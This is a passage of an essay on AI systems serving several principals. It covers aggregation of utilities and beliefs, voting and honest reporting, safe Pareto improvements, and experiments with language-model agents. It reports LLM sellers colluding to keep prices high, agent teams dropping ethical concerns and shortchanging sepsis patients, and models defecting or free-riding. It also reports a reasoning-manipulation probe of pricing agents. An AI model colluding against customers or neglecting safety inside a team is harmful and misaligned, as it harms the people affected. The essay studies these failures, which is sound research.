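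The procedure formally resembles Bayesian updating. A system with shifting weights follows the same policy as one that assumes a hidden coin has determined both whose beliefs about the world are true, Alice's or Bob's, and whose utility counts. The second system tries to do well under that assumption and updates its beliefs about the coin. Critch calls the coin a fiction, since observing the weather can't establish that Alice's wishes matter more. Her weight rises because both principals would have chosen shifting weights beforehand.

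A similar shift can occur when principals agree on all the facts but some are more patient than others. Suppose Alice counts a point next year as half a point now, and Bob counts it as 0.9. If their weights start equal, a plan that is Pareto optimal today gives Bob's interests 1.8 times as much weight as Alice's in a year, and about ten times as much in four years. Harsanyi's theorem still holds for their total utilities, but the system has to keep track of how long it has been running. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) states the general result in its title, where "non-Markovian" means that the reward depends on the history as well as the present state.

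### Whether the loser would keep the bargain

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small system of this kind that moves around a grid representing a frozen lake. One principal wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice sends one move in five in the wrong direction.

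When every move succeeded, the system first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. Each success multiplies the ratio of the weights by 1/0.8, so eight multiply it by about six. On slippery ice, the first move went astray. The principal who had considered this impossible lost all their weight, and no later observation could restore it.

Desai and colleagues also measured how the losing principal's expectations changed. At each step, they ran 100 simulations in the world the loser believed in. The supporter of goal 2 remained optimistic until the system turned, when their expected reward fell sharply. The supporter of goal 1 lost hope immediately. Once their expectations fall, a principal might be tempted to stop cooperating.

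Critch and Russell acknowledge that the contract works only if the principals are willing to uphold it after it has settled their bets. Bob faces the same problem as someone who has promised to hide a Low card and then receives one. He agreed to the policy before he saw the cake, but once he learns it is red, he would prefer to renegotiate. If the loser can always force the robot to split the cake, both of them expect 20 and gain nothing from betting. The temptation to renegotiate could be very large if the system is valuable enough, since three wet days are enough to give one side almost all the control.

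It is also unclear whether anyone should want the bargain to hold. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, and each thinks he has at least an 85 per cent chance of winning, so each expects fighting to be worth at least 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1. Both prefer to fight only because at least one of them is wrong about his chances. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society has no reason to respect this kind of unanimity.

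*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) turns the objection into a test. Everyone must prefer the proposed deal, and there must be a single belief under which they would all still prefer it. A deal in which an investor funds a start-up can pass even if the investor is less optimistic than the founder, because the investor is better able to bear the risk. The cake bet fails because Alice would prefer it to splitting the cake only if red were more than two thirds likely, and Bob only if red were less than one third likely. An outsider who added up their utilities would also object, because the total is always 30 under the bet and 40 if they split the cake.

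But the realistic alternative to the bet may be competition rather than splitting the cake. Critch and Russell were mainly worried about two countries that can't agree on a shared AI system and race to build separate ones. If competing robots would leave Alice and Bob with 5 each, the bet passes the test against that alternative, since both would prefer the bet if they thought red and green were equally likely. Shifting weights are therefore easier to justify as a way to get suspicious parties to share a system than as an account of what is best for them.

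### Votes and honest reports

So far the robot has known what everyone wants. Suppose instead that it has to ask Alice, Bob and Carol to rank three dishes for dinner.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | Curry | Pasta | Soup |
| **Bob** | Pasta | Soup | Curry |
| **Carol** | Soup | Curry | Pasta |

Two of the three prefer curry to pasta, two prefer pasta to soup, and two prefer soup to curry. Majority voting on each pair therefore gives no ranking, even though every voter ranks the meals consistently.

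Arrow's theorem generalises the difficulty. It applies to any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. If the rule puts one option above another whenever every voter does, and ranks each pair using only the voters' rankings of that pair, then one voter is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's. Majority voting meets these two conditions and has no dictator, so it must sometimes produce an inconsistent group ranking, as it does here.

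The robot could decide by holding a vote between curry and pasta, and then one between the winner and soup. If everyone votes honestly, curry wins the first vote and soup wins the second, which is Alice's worst result. But if Alice votes for pasta in the first round, even though she prefers curry, pasta beats curry and then soup, and she gets her second choice.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that if at least three options can win and voters may have any ranking, every rule that doesn't use chance either has a dictator or sometimes lets a voter gain by lying. This may not hold if the possible rankings are limited. Suppose the family only has to choose how hot to make the curry, and each person likes it less the further it is from their favourite strength. If the robot uses the middle of the three favourites, nobody can gain by lying.

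Harsanyi's sum avoids Arrow's theorem because it uses the strength of people's preferences as well as their order, but this makes honesty even more important. With equal weights, the robot splits the cake, but if Alice claims that a whole cake is worth 50 to her, giving her all of it scores 50 and splitting it scores 40. Critch notes that a principal could also exaggerate how well they would do without the shared system, or misstate their beliefs.

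People can also mislead a robot that learns from their behaviour. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the game that MIRI illustrates with a toddler, to any number of people. People first choose among several options and receive a payoff from each choice. The robot watches and then acts to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs. Anyone who chooses misleadingly to influence the robot has to give up some of the payoff from their own choices.

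How much this deters them depends on how long the robot will act afterwards. Suppose Alice loses 1 point with each misleading choice, and ten of them would gain her an extra 0.2 points in every later round. Lying then benefits her if the robot works for more than 50 rounds, which a household robot would easily do. Five months later, in a second paper called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) found a way around Gibbard's theorem for a game of this kind. Their method of inferring preferences, which they call sufficiently "collegial", has no dictator and allows more than two outcomes, yet honesty is each person's best strategy whatever the others do.

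### Language models as voting systems

Developers of language models combine the wishes of many people, even if they don't think of this as voting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a scoring function on those comparisons, then train the model to score well. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this process as an implicit social choice rule that compresses varied judgements into a single reward or policy.

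The compression can lose both minority preferences and the strength of people's preferences. A common scoring function assumes that people prefer answer X to answer Y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between the scores. If 60 per cent of people choose X, then d is about 0.4. A model trained only to maximise the score will give X every time, so the other 40 per cent will never get the answer they prefer. In practice, developers also keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, which softens the effect. If X is worth 1 point more than Y to each of 60 people, but Y is worth 3 points more than X to each of the other 40, an equally weighted sum favours Y by 120 to 60. Developers can't learn this from the comparisons, because people report only which answer they prefer, not how strongly they prefer it.

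The dinner preferences cause a different failure. If a third of the people rank answers the way Alice ranks dishes, a third the way Bob does and a third the way Carol does, each answer wins one of its comparisons by two to one and loses the other by the same margin. The best-fitting scores are then all equal, as if nobody cared which answer the model gives, even though everyone does.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, argues that social choice theory makes the value judgements in such procedures explicit, so people can compare them mathematically. A developer can use the theory to find out which desirable properties conflict, but still has to decide which to give up. The main themes of *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* include manipulation by the people who give feedback and the question of who should govern the process. *Beyond Preferences in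 AI Alignment* raises practical, political and foundational objections to treating the alignment of AI with many people as preference aggregation.

Some supporters of this work also support the research on cooperation. Conitzer is among those who argue that social choice should guide alignment, and the Cooperative AI Foundation helped to fund *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). This work appeared too late to affect what Demski and Garrabrant wrote in 2018, but anyone who says today that AI researchers neglect multiple principals has to take it into account.

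### Sending a representative to play

People who can't agree on a shared AI system may each use their own. In a delegated game, every principal chooses a representative and gives it instructions, and the representatives then play against each other. Suppose two representatives bargain over a contract, and each can either demand a large share or yield.

| | Column demands | Column yields |
|---|---|---|
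| **Row demands** | −10, −10 | 8, 2 |
| **Row yields** | 2, 8 | 5, 5 |

The game has two equilibria in which one representative demands and the other yields. In a third, each demands 20 per cent of the time, so they clash 4 per cent of the time and each principal gets 4.4 on average. The principals could agree to skip the game and take 5 each, but a principal who expects to win 8 would refuse. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) uses a similar choice, between a game of Chicken and $5 each, to show that which game is better can depend on which equilibrium the players would reach, which is unknown.

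Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements to avoid this problem. The principals change their instructions in a way that is guaranteed to leave nobody worse off, even if they don't know which equilibrium their representatives would have reached. Here, they could replace real demands with token ones. A token demand works like a real one, except that when both sides make one, the deal falls through and each principal gets 0 instead of −10. The principals also tell their representatives to treat this outcome as if it were still worth −10.

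Nothing has changed from the representatives' point of view, so they should clash exactly as often as before. If they clash with probability k, each principal gains 10 × k on average. In the equilibrium with random choices, each principal's average payoff rises from 4.4 to 4.8.

The instruction to pretend is essential. If the representatives knew that a clash was worth 0, each would demand 60 per cent of the time in the corresponding equilibrium. They would clash 36 per cent of the time, and the principals would get 3.2 each, less than before they made clashes less harmful. The surrogate goals that Clifton discusses rely on the same device, since the target's representative has to care about the pile of sand.

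The guarantee assumes that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way, an assumption that *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally. This is reasonable for software that sees only the payoffs it is given, but less so for a system that understands why its principal changed them. Each side also needs evidence that the other has changed its instructions, because a real demand might beat a token one. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* studies commitments that others can check afterwards. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the representatives renegotiate instead. They work out what their original programs would have done, and if the result is wasteful, they switch to an outcome that is better for both.

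Even a perfect improvement of this kind does not resolve the main dispute, because one side may still get 8 and the other 2, and the two principals still disagree about who should get which. There may not even be a stable way for them to instruct their representatives. *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (2026) discusses an example with two principals who can either use or ignore reports from agents with private information. If the second principal ignores the reports, the first does best to use them, and then the second does best to use them too. But this gives an agent a reason to lie to the first principal. The first then does better to ignore the reports, and then so does the second, which restarts the cycle.

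### What a solution to robust delegation would provide

MIRI described robust delegation as a problem with one initial agent and one successor. A complete solution would let anyone build a more capable system and rely on it to pursue the goals they gave it.

| Problem with several principals | What the solution would provide | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared beliefs | A system that maximises the agreed sum | The weights |
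| Different beliefs | A system that shifts the weights as agreed | Whether the loser upholds the deal |
| Learning what people want | Accurate inference from honest behaviour | People's reasons to mislead |
| Voting | A system that applies the chosen rule | Which of Arrow's conditions to give up |
| Delegated games | Representatives that follow instructions | What instructions the principals choose |
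| Safe Pareto improvements | Representatives that treat a harmless clash as a disaster | Who gets the larger share |

The middle column is more useful than critics of the list tend to suggest. An AI system that quietly went back to pursuing its principal's real payoffs would ruin a safe Pareto improvement, and two owners who share a robot are better off if both can trust it. But the entries in the last column would remain even if every system did exactly what its instructions required, so they are not unfinished parts of robust delegation.

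Critch ranks six obstacles to using his result in real negotiations by how difficult he thinks they are. Giving people reasons to be honest comes fifth. The hardest is that his model sharply separates the machine from its environment, even though someone might copy or simulate the machine. He warns that without a better decision theory, the principals might unknowingly choose a policy that is open to extortion. Critch later gave agent foundations a low score for helpfulness, but the obstacle he ranked hardest here is an embedded agency problem.

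### A group as one principal

A defender of the list could reply that the initial agent doesn't have to be one person. Critch and Krueger themselves count an institution as a single stakeholder if it is united enough. If a couple or a company acts as one agent, robust delegation applies to it unchanged.

The reply works well when the members have the same beliefs and have agreed on how to weight their utilities. By Harsanyi's theorem, they can then act as a single agent with a single utility function, and the robot can serve that agent as it would serve one person.

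Different beliefs make this harder. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) asks whether such a group can still be an orthodox rational agent, one that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It can't if it simply averages its members' probabilities. In his version of the duel, the group's average probabilities for three possible situations are 50, 10 and 40 per cent. If everyone learns that the third is false, applying Bayes' rule to these averages raises the first to 50/60, or about 83 per cent. But if the two gentlemen update separately and the group then averages their new beliefs, the result is 72 per cent. The group's preferences then depend on whether it averages before or after the news, so it can't rely on itself to carry out its plans. This is a form of the problem that MIRI raises about an agent and its future selves.

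Dietrich proves that, under modest conditions, a group avoids the inconsistency only if it combines beliefs geometrically, by multiplying the members' probabilities, each raised to a fixed power, and rescaling the results. It combines utilities by a weighted sum. With equal weights, Alice and Bob together would consider a red cake 50 per cent likely. They would value the bet at 15 each and split the cake, although each separately expects 27 from the bet. So they can be one rational agent, but only if that agent sometimes overrules them when they agree. Someone who considers the bet no more respectable than the duel may accept this, but two countries deciding whether to give up their own AI systems might not.

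If they insist on the bet, the defender can still write the whole contract as the goal of a single agent, because a system with shifting weights acts just like one agent that is uncertain which way the imaginary coin landed. But robust delegation also requires the successor to accept corrections from the initial agent. Suppose it has rained and Alice has nine tenths of the weight. Bob tells the robot to stop so that they can renegotiate, and Alice tells it to carry on. The contract can't give the robot orders, so any correction has to come from Alice and Bob, who disagree.

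## Experiments with language-model agents

The theorems about voting, oracles and proof-searching programs concern ideal players, who never misread a rule or lose track of their goals. Language models make both mistakes, but they can follow a written description of almost any game, so researchers can put the same model in a prisoner's dilemma, a simulated market or a team of programmers and record what it does. These experiments can't settle the logical claim, because no existing model meets the standard set by the problem list. They are more useful for testing the practical claim, because people already use language models to take actions as well as answer questions.

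### Defection in one-shot games

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which reasons before answering. They prompted each model to maximise its own points and ran every possible match-up three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

The experiments used four social dilemmas. One was the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier. Another was the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both players receive that amount. If they differ, the player who named the lower price receives that price plus $2, and the other receives the lower price minus $2. If both name $5, either could get $6 by dropping to $4. The same reasoning, repeated, leads them down to $2, much as the two AI systems kept lowering the quality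 of their halves of a service.

In the trust game, if the investor invests and the partner shares the returns, each gets 10. If the partner keeps everything, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. If neither cooperates, each gets 4. In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally. A player who contributes gives up 1 point and gets only half a point back from it, but everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.

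The five newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and contributed about 20 per cent of the time in the public goods game. Qwen3-30B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini defected like the rest, so models can defect without extended reasoning.

This result is not evidence of bad alignment, because a model that defects when told to maximise its own points is following its instructions. Tewolde and colleagues chose this instruction to match the standard assumptions of game theory, and the newer models behaved as the theory predicts. The experiment doesn't establish what the same models would do if two neighbours asked them to settle a dispute.

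Bad outcomes also had causes other than conflicting payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues also included a stag hunt, in which GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to reach the better equilibrium.

### Four ways to change the rules

Tewolde and colleagues then tested the same models on the same four dilemmas, adding mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. With repetition, the same players have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round, so a game lasts five rounds on average. With reputation, players change partners each round and can see how a new partner behaved before.

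A mediator is a third party that announces its plan in advance and moves for any player who delegates to it. Suppose a mediator in the prisoner's dilemma will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never gives a player a lower payoff than defecting, and it raises the payoff from 1 to 2 if the other player also delegates.

Contracts transfer points between players depending on their moves. If the players agree that anyone who defects must give the other player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator yields 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector yields 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 from mutual defection. In the experiments, the models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

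Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these mechanisms can support cooperation in equilibrium. For repetition and a detailed version of reputation, the proof assumes a high enough chance of further rounds. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't determine what the models will do. The table gives the models' average payoffs over the four dilemmas, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

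| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including earlier partners' histories | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn the most. Without a mechanism, selection eliminates GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperates, but with one it favours the models that cooperate reliably. These near-perfect scores are a little misleading, because the simulation only changes how common the six models are and can't produce a new model that has learned to exploit the others.

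The averages also don't show how the players divided the gains. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, but a person whose agent gave away half the benefit would probably judge it more harshly.

The models behaved most strangely under the reputation mechanism, cooperating less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Reputation also worked better when further rounds were less likely, even though a selfish player then has less reason to protect its reputation. Reputation's low scores may therefore reflect the models' trouble interpreting the histories. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts and mediators did better because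 they make it easier to see what has changed. He also warns that different versions of the mechanisms tested could change the ranking.

### Cooperation with apparent copies

Tewolde also describes follow-up experiments related to a question that "Embedded Agency" left open about how similar two agents must be before one has reason to cooperate with the other. The experimenters gave language models a score for how similar their decisions were to the other player's, and the models generally cooperated more when the score was higher.

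The models didn't use the score sensibly, though. Their behaviour changed little when the experimenters replaced meaningful scores with random ones, and they tended to overestimate their similarity to other models. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that estimates a 90 per cent chance that the other player will mirror its move has reason to cooperate, but if the true chance is zero, it loses a point in every game by cooperating. Anyone who could tamper with the score could exploit this.

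This is some evidence that a problem on Demski and Garrabrant's list matters for strategic interaction in practice. The models already act as if similarity were a reason to cooperate, but they have no reliable way to determine when it is one.

### Free-riding and reasoning

Earlier experiments had suggested that reasoning caused defection. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The pool grew by 60 per cent and the group then shared it equally, so a player in a group of seven got back about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed.

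Players could also choose between two groups each round. In one group, members could spend one token to reward another member with one token or to punish a member by taking three away. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues defined free-riding as contributing five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
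| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

Each player would get 52 if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed or punished. With high reasoning, o3-mini got less than 40 even though it contributed more than half its tokens, presumably because punishments destroyed the gains. All the models preferred rewards to punishment, whereas people in an earlier experiment of the same kind mostly used punishment.

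The link with reasoning is weaker than the title suggests. o1-preview and o3-mini with high reasoning had only one run each, while the other models had five. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and one of them, o3-mini with medium reasoning, never free-rode. The later finding that models without reasoning also defect is another reason to doubt that reasoning is the main cause.

GPT-4o, which took part in both sets of experiments, never free-rode in the 15-round game but did so about 80 per cent of the time in the one-shot game. The prompts for the longer game didn't give the players a goal, while those for the one-shot game told them to maximise their own points. The longer game also let players respond to each other and use sanctions. Any of these differences could explain its different behaviour, so it makes little sense to call GPT-4o cooperative without describing the situation.

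To check whether their results depended on the exact set-up, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the game's parameters and rewrote the prompt as a story. Llama continued to cooperate and o1-mini continued to defect. This makes it less likely that the results came from the prompt's particular wording, but the researchers ran the check on only those two models.

Older findings are mainly of historical interest because developers have since replaced most of the models tested. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues simulated communities of language models that harvested a shared resource, and the smaller models often exhausted it. Fontana and colleagues found that models of that generation were more forgiving than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

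### Models that write and read programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can analyse other programs' code without the formal proofs that FairBot uses. They gave models the code of 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates.

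The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed the comments and the strategies' names. When they also replaced every other name in the code with nonsense, its accuracy fell only to 84 per cent. The model was therefore not just recognising labels such as "tit for tat", although it may still have recognised the structure of famous strategies from its training data.

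An accuracy of 88 per cent could be enough to support cooperation. Suppose a program in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma cooperates whenever a reader with this accuracy predicts that you will cooperate, and defects otherwise. If the reader's errors are equally common for cooperators and defectors, cooperating gets you 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 on average, and defecting gets you 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 3 = 1.24. Cooperating is better as long as the reader is right more than three quarters of the time.

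The benchmark was easier than this imagined game because the models had to predict behaviour towards a simple, fixed opponent. They therefore avoided the circular problem of predicting a program that predicts them. It was also easier because the strategies' programmers had no reason to fool a language model.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of Kimi K2 agents write programs to play against each other. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to also avoid deception and exploitation, and others to deceive when it helped. In each of ten rounds of writing, an agent could see its opponent's previous program before submitting a new one. The new programs then played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or a coin-collecting game on a grid, and could read each other's code as they played. The researchers repeated the whole process ten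 times.

The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate number of points to the other two types. Over time, the programs became simpler in the prisoner's dilemma, where they settled on variants of tit for tat, and more complicated in the coin game. One deceptive agent wrote a program that simulated its opponent's reply to each possible move and chose the move with the best result.

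Programs in both games used the opponent's code most in the first round of writing and much less afterwards. The agents learned to rely on what had already happened in the game, which a program in a one-shot dilemma can't do. The experiment only partly tests program equilibrium, because ten rounds of play allow ordinary reciprocity.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated selection among the three types of agent. Payoff-maximising agents took over in the coin game, while in the prisoner's dilemma either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting population. The researchers call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. That term overstates the result, because the simulation compared only three sets of instructions for one model, whereas a program equilibrium requires that no player could gain by switching to any other program.

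### Sellers that keep prices high

Researchers study collusion between sellers by having language models set prices in a simulated market. They usually compare these prices with the equilibrium price when the sellers meet only once and with the price that a single owner of both firms would choose. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses both benchmarks for two GPT-4o sellers over 300 rounds.

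*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language models raised prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they avoided price cuts partly because they expected retaliation. To test this, Fish and colleagues inserted worries about a price war into an agent's reasoning and let the agent continue from there. It then chose significantly higher prices, which is better evidence that such worries raise prices than the agent's own explanation. Small changes to the prompt could also substantially change how far prices rose.

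The number and variety of sellers also affect collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two patient agents set prices about 22 per cent above the competitive equilibrium. The figure rose to 36 per cent with three agents, but fell to 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Collusion weakened when the agents differed in patience, and it broke down when language models faced sellers that used an older learning algorithm.

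These contrary results matter because many experiments use copies of one model to stand in for rival firms, and copies may be unusually good at interpreting each other's prices. But adding sellers doesn't always restore competition. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), firms run by GPT-4 decided how much to produce, and average prices were 12 to 32 per cent above the equilibrium level. An experiment with six firms gave similar results. The two studies used different kinds of market, so it isn't clear why one found so much less collusion in larger groups.

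The pricing experiments show a harm that a test of one agent could miss. Each agent makes money for its seller, which is presumably what the seller wants, and only the customers lose. The experiments also complicate the results on cooperation mechanisms, because the repeated interaction that helped in the social dilemmas lets sellers keep prices high. Tewolde acknowledges that more cooperation isn't always safer and lists collusion among the questions he and his colleagues are still studying.

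### Aligned agents in a team

The most direct tests of whether alignment carries over to groups compare one agent with a team of copies of the same model on the same task. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used 12 tasks in which business goals conflict with ethical ones. Ten were based on cases in which United States agencies had taken action against companies. In these, agents acted as consultants to a client, such as a bank that wanted higher profits. In the other two, agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

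With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. Another language model graded the consultants' proposals on a seven-point ethics scale, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more tasks, but 2.27 points remained after Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them also found the teams' proposals less ethical, though by a smaller margin.

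The records of the teams' work suggest how this happened. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while agents with a narrow task, such as financial projections, went ahead with their work. Other agents ignored emails that raised concerns and then stopped writing to the senders. When one consultant refused to take part, the rest continued without it. When an agent works alone, its refusal ends the project, but in a team it may only remove the agent most likely to object.

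Shen and colleagues did not find this gap in every model. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a team, and differences appeared in only some of its scenarios. Teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 in the news task because single agents and teams improved by the same amount.

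Later results don't support the idea that better models would eventually solve the problem. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the two software tasks to five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each model and arrangement. Each team had one project manager and eight programmers. The table shows how many percentage points lower a team's average safety score was than a single agent's.

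| Model | Sepsis treatment | News recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap in one task and the smallest in the other. A good score for a single agent, or for a team on another task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

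The safety score in the sepsis task is the share of sepsis cases that the software selects for treatment. Treatment costs $4,000 per patient and discharge costs $500. The agents had instructions to treat at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety target meant treating at least 27 of them. That would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, even if the software treated nobody else. The budget covers treatment for only 14 people, so the agents could not meet both goals.

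Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice between these goals as the aligned one. That is reasonable when a missed case is fatal, but a team that stays closer to its budget is still pursuing one of the goals it was given. The experiment provides stronger evidence that dividing the work among agents changes which goal takes priority, even though nobody has decided that it should.

All the agents in these experiments worked for one principal towards a shared goal, so their failures most resemble failures of subsystem alignment, which Demski and Garrabrant already list as a problem. However, Demski and Garrabrant were worried about subsystems with their own goals, such as a program whose only goal is to knead dough. In these experiments, each programmer did its assigned work, but nobody looked after the whole. The studies support the view that aligned agents don't automatically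 make an aligned group, but they don't test what happens when agents serve people who disagree. The game experiments share this limitation, since the players' interests conflict only because the experimenters assigned them different points.

### Repairs to one agent and repairs to the team

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to make teams behave more like single agents. In the sepsis task, telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap, which suggests that the problem did not lie in each agent's attitude. Having agents review each other's work didn't close it either, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 somewhat.

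Putting one programmer in charge of safety, with permission to change anyone's code, was more effective. In the most reliable arrangement, the project manager also wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before work began. In the sepsis task, this combination brought the safety scores of all five models back to about the level of a single agent. It also worked well in the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

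Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They used a language model to check the agents' records for whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis software, noticed that it was harming patients, or tried to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the safety advantage of single agents over teams. This is a statistical association, and the model had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements. The same behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task.

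*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) also reports that individual safety training failed to carry over when one model delegated work to others, and that no single remedy fully solved the problem. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) examines how a group's size affects its collective bias, building on earlier evidence that a group of individually safe agents may not be safe. The two studies of Claude teams are not independent, since everyone who worked on the second had also worked on the first. Most of the first study's researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the second study tested only Anthropic's models.

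The successful repair also requires someone who can appoint a safety lead and let it overrule the other agents. A company can do this for its own programmers. When agents from two companies negotiate, each company could appoint a lead for its own side, but neither would have any reason to let the other's lead rewrite its agent.

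## Observations of deployed systems

Rival companies were using pricing software years before anyone built agents from language models, so the fullest record of deployed systems with many principals comes from shops and petrol stations. These cases involve real money, but nobody randomly assigns the software to companies, and companies rarely publish more than they have to, so causes are much harder to establish than in an experiment.

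### Petrol prices in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority, which passes the prices to websites and apps so that drivers can find cheap fuel. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records to study what happened after machine-learning pricing software became widely available in 2017. In a 2021 draft, they describe minute-by-minute prices for 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. They measured each station's margin, which is its price without tax minus the wholesale price.

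Stations don't announce which software they use, so the researchers had to infer it from how prices moved. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, explain the final method in a short article with the same title. They measured how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly its prices responded to the cost of crude oil and to local weather. For each of the four measures, they found the week of the sharpest change. If at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter.

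About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software reached the German market. According to the draft, stations where the frequency of price changes shifted went from about six price changes a day to nine.

Adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, so simply comparing them with other stations would be misleading. The researchers instead predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A head office can subsidise new software or train staff to use it, which makes a station more likely to adopt for reasons unrelated to local conditions. This standard technique would give the wrong answer if brands that promoted the software also changed their pricing in other ways at the same time.

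By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on average. Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no clear increase. Better demand prediction alone should have raised their margins too, so the increase elsewhere probably came from a change in competition.

The most informative markets have only two stations. The draft compares those where neither station, one station or both had adopted.

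| Stations that had adopted | Change in the market's average margin |
|---|---|
| One of two | No statistically significant change |
| Both | 3.2 cents per litre higher, or about 38 per cent |

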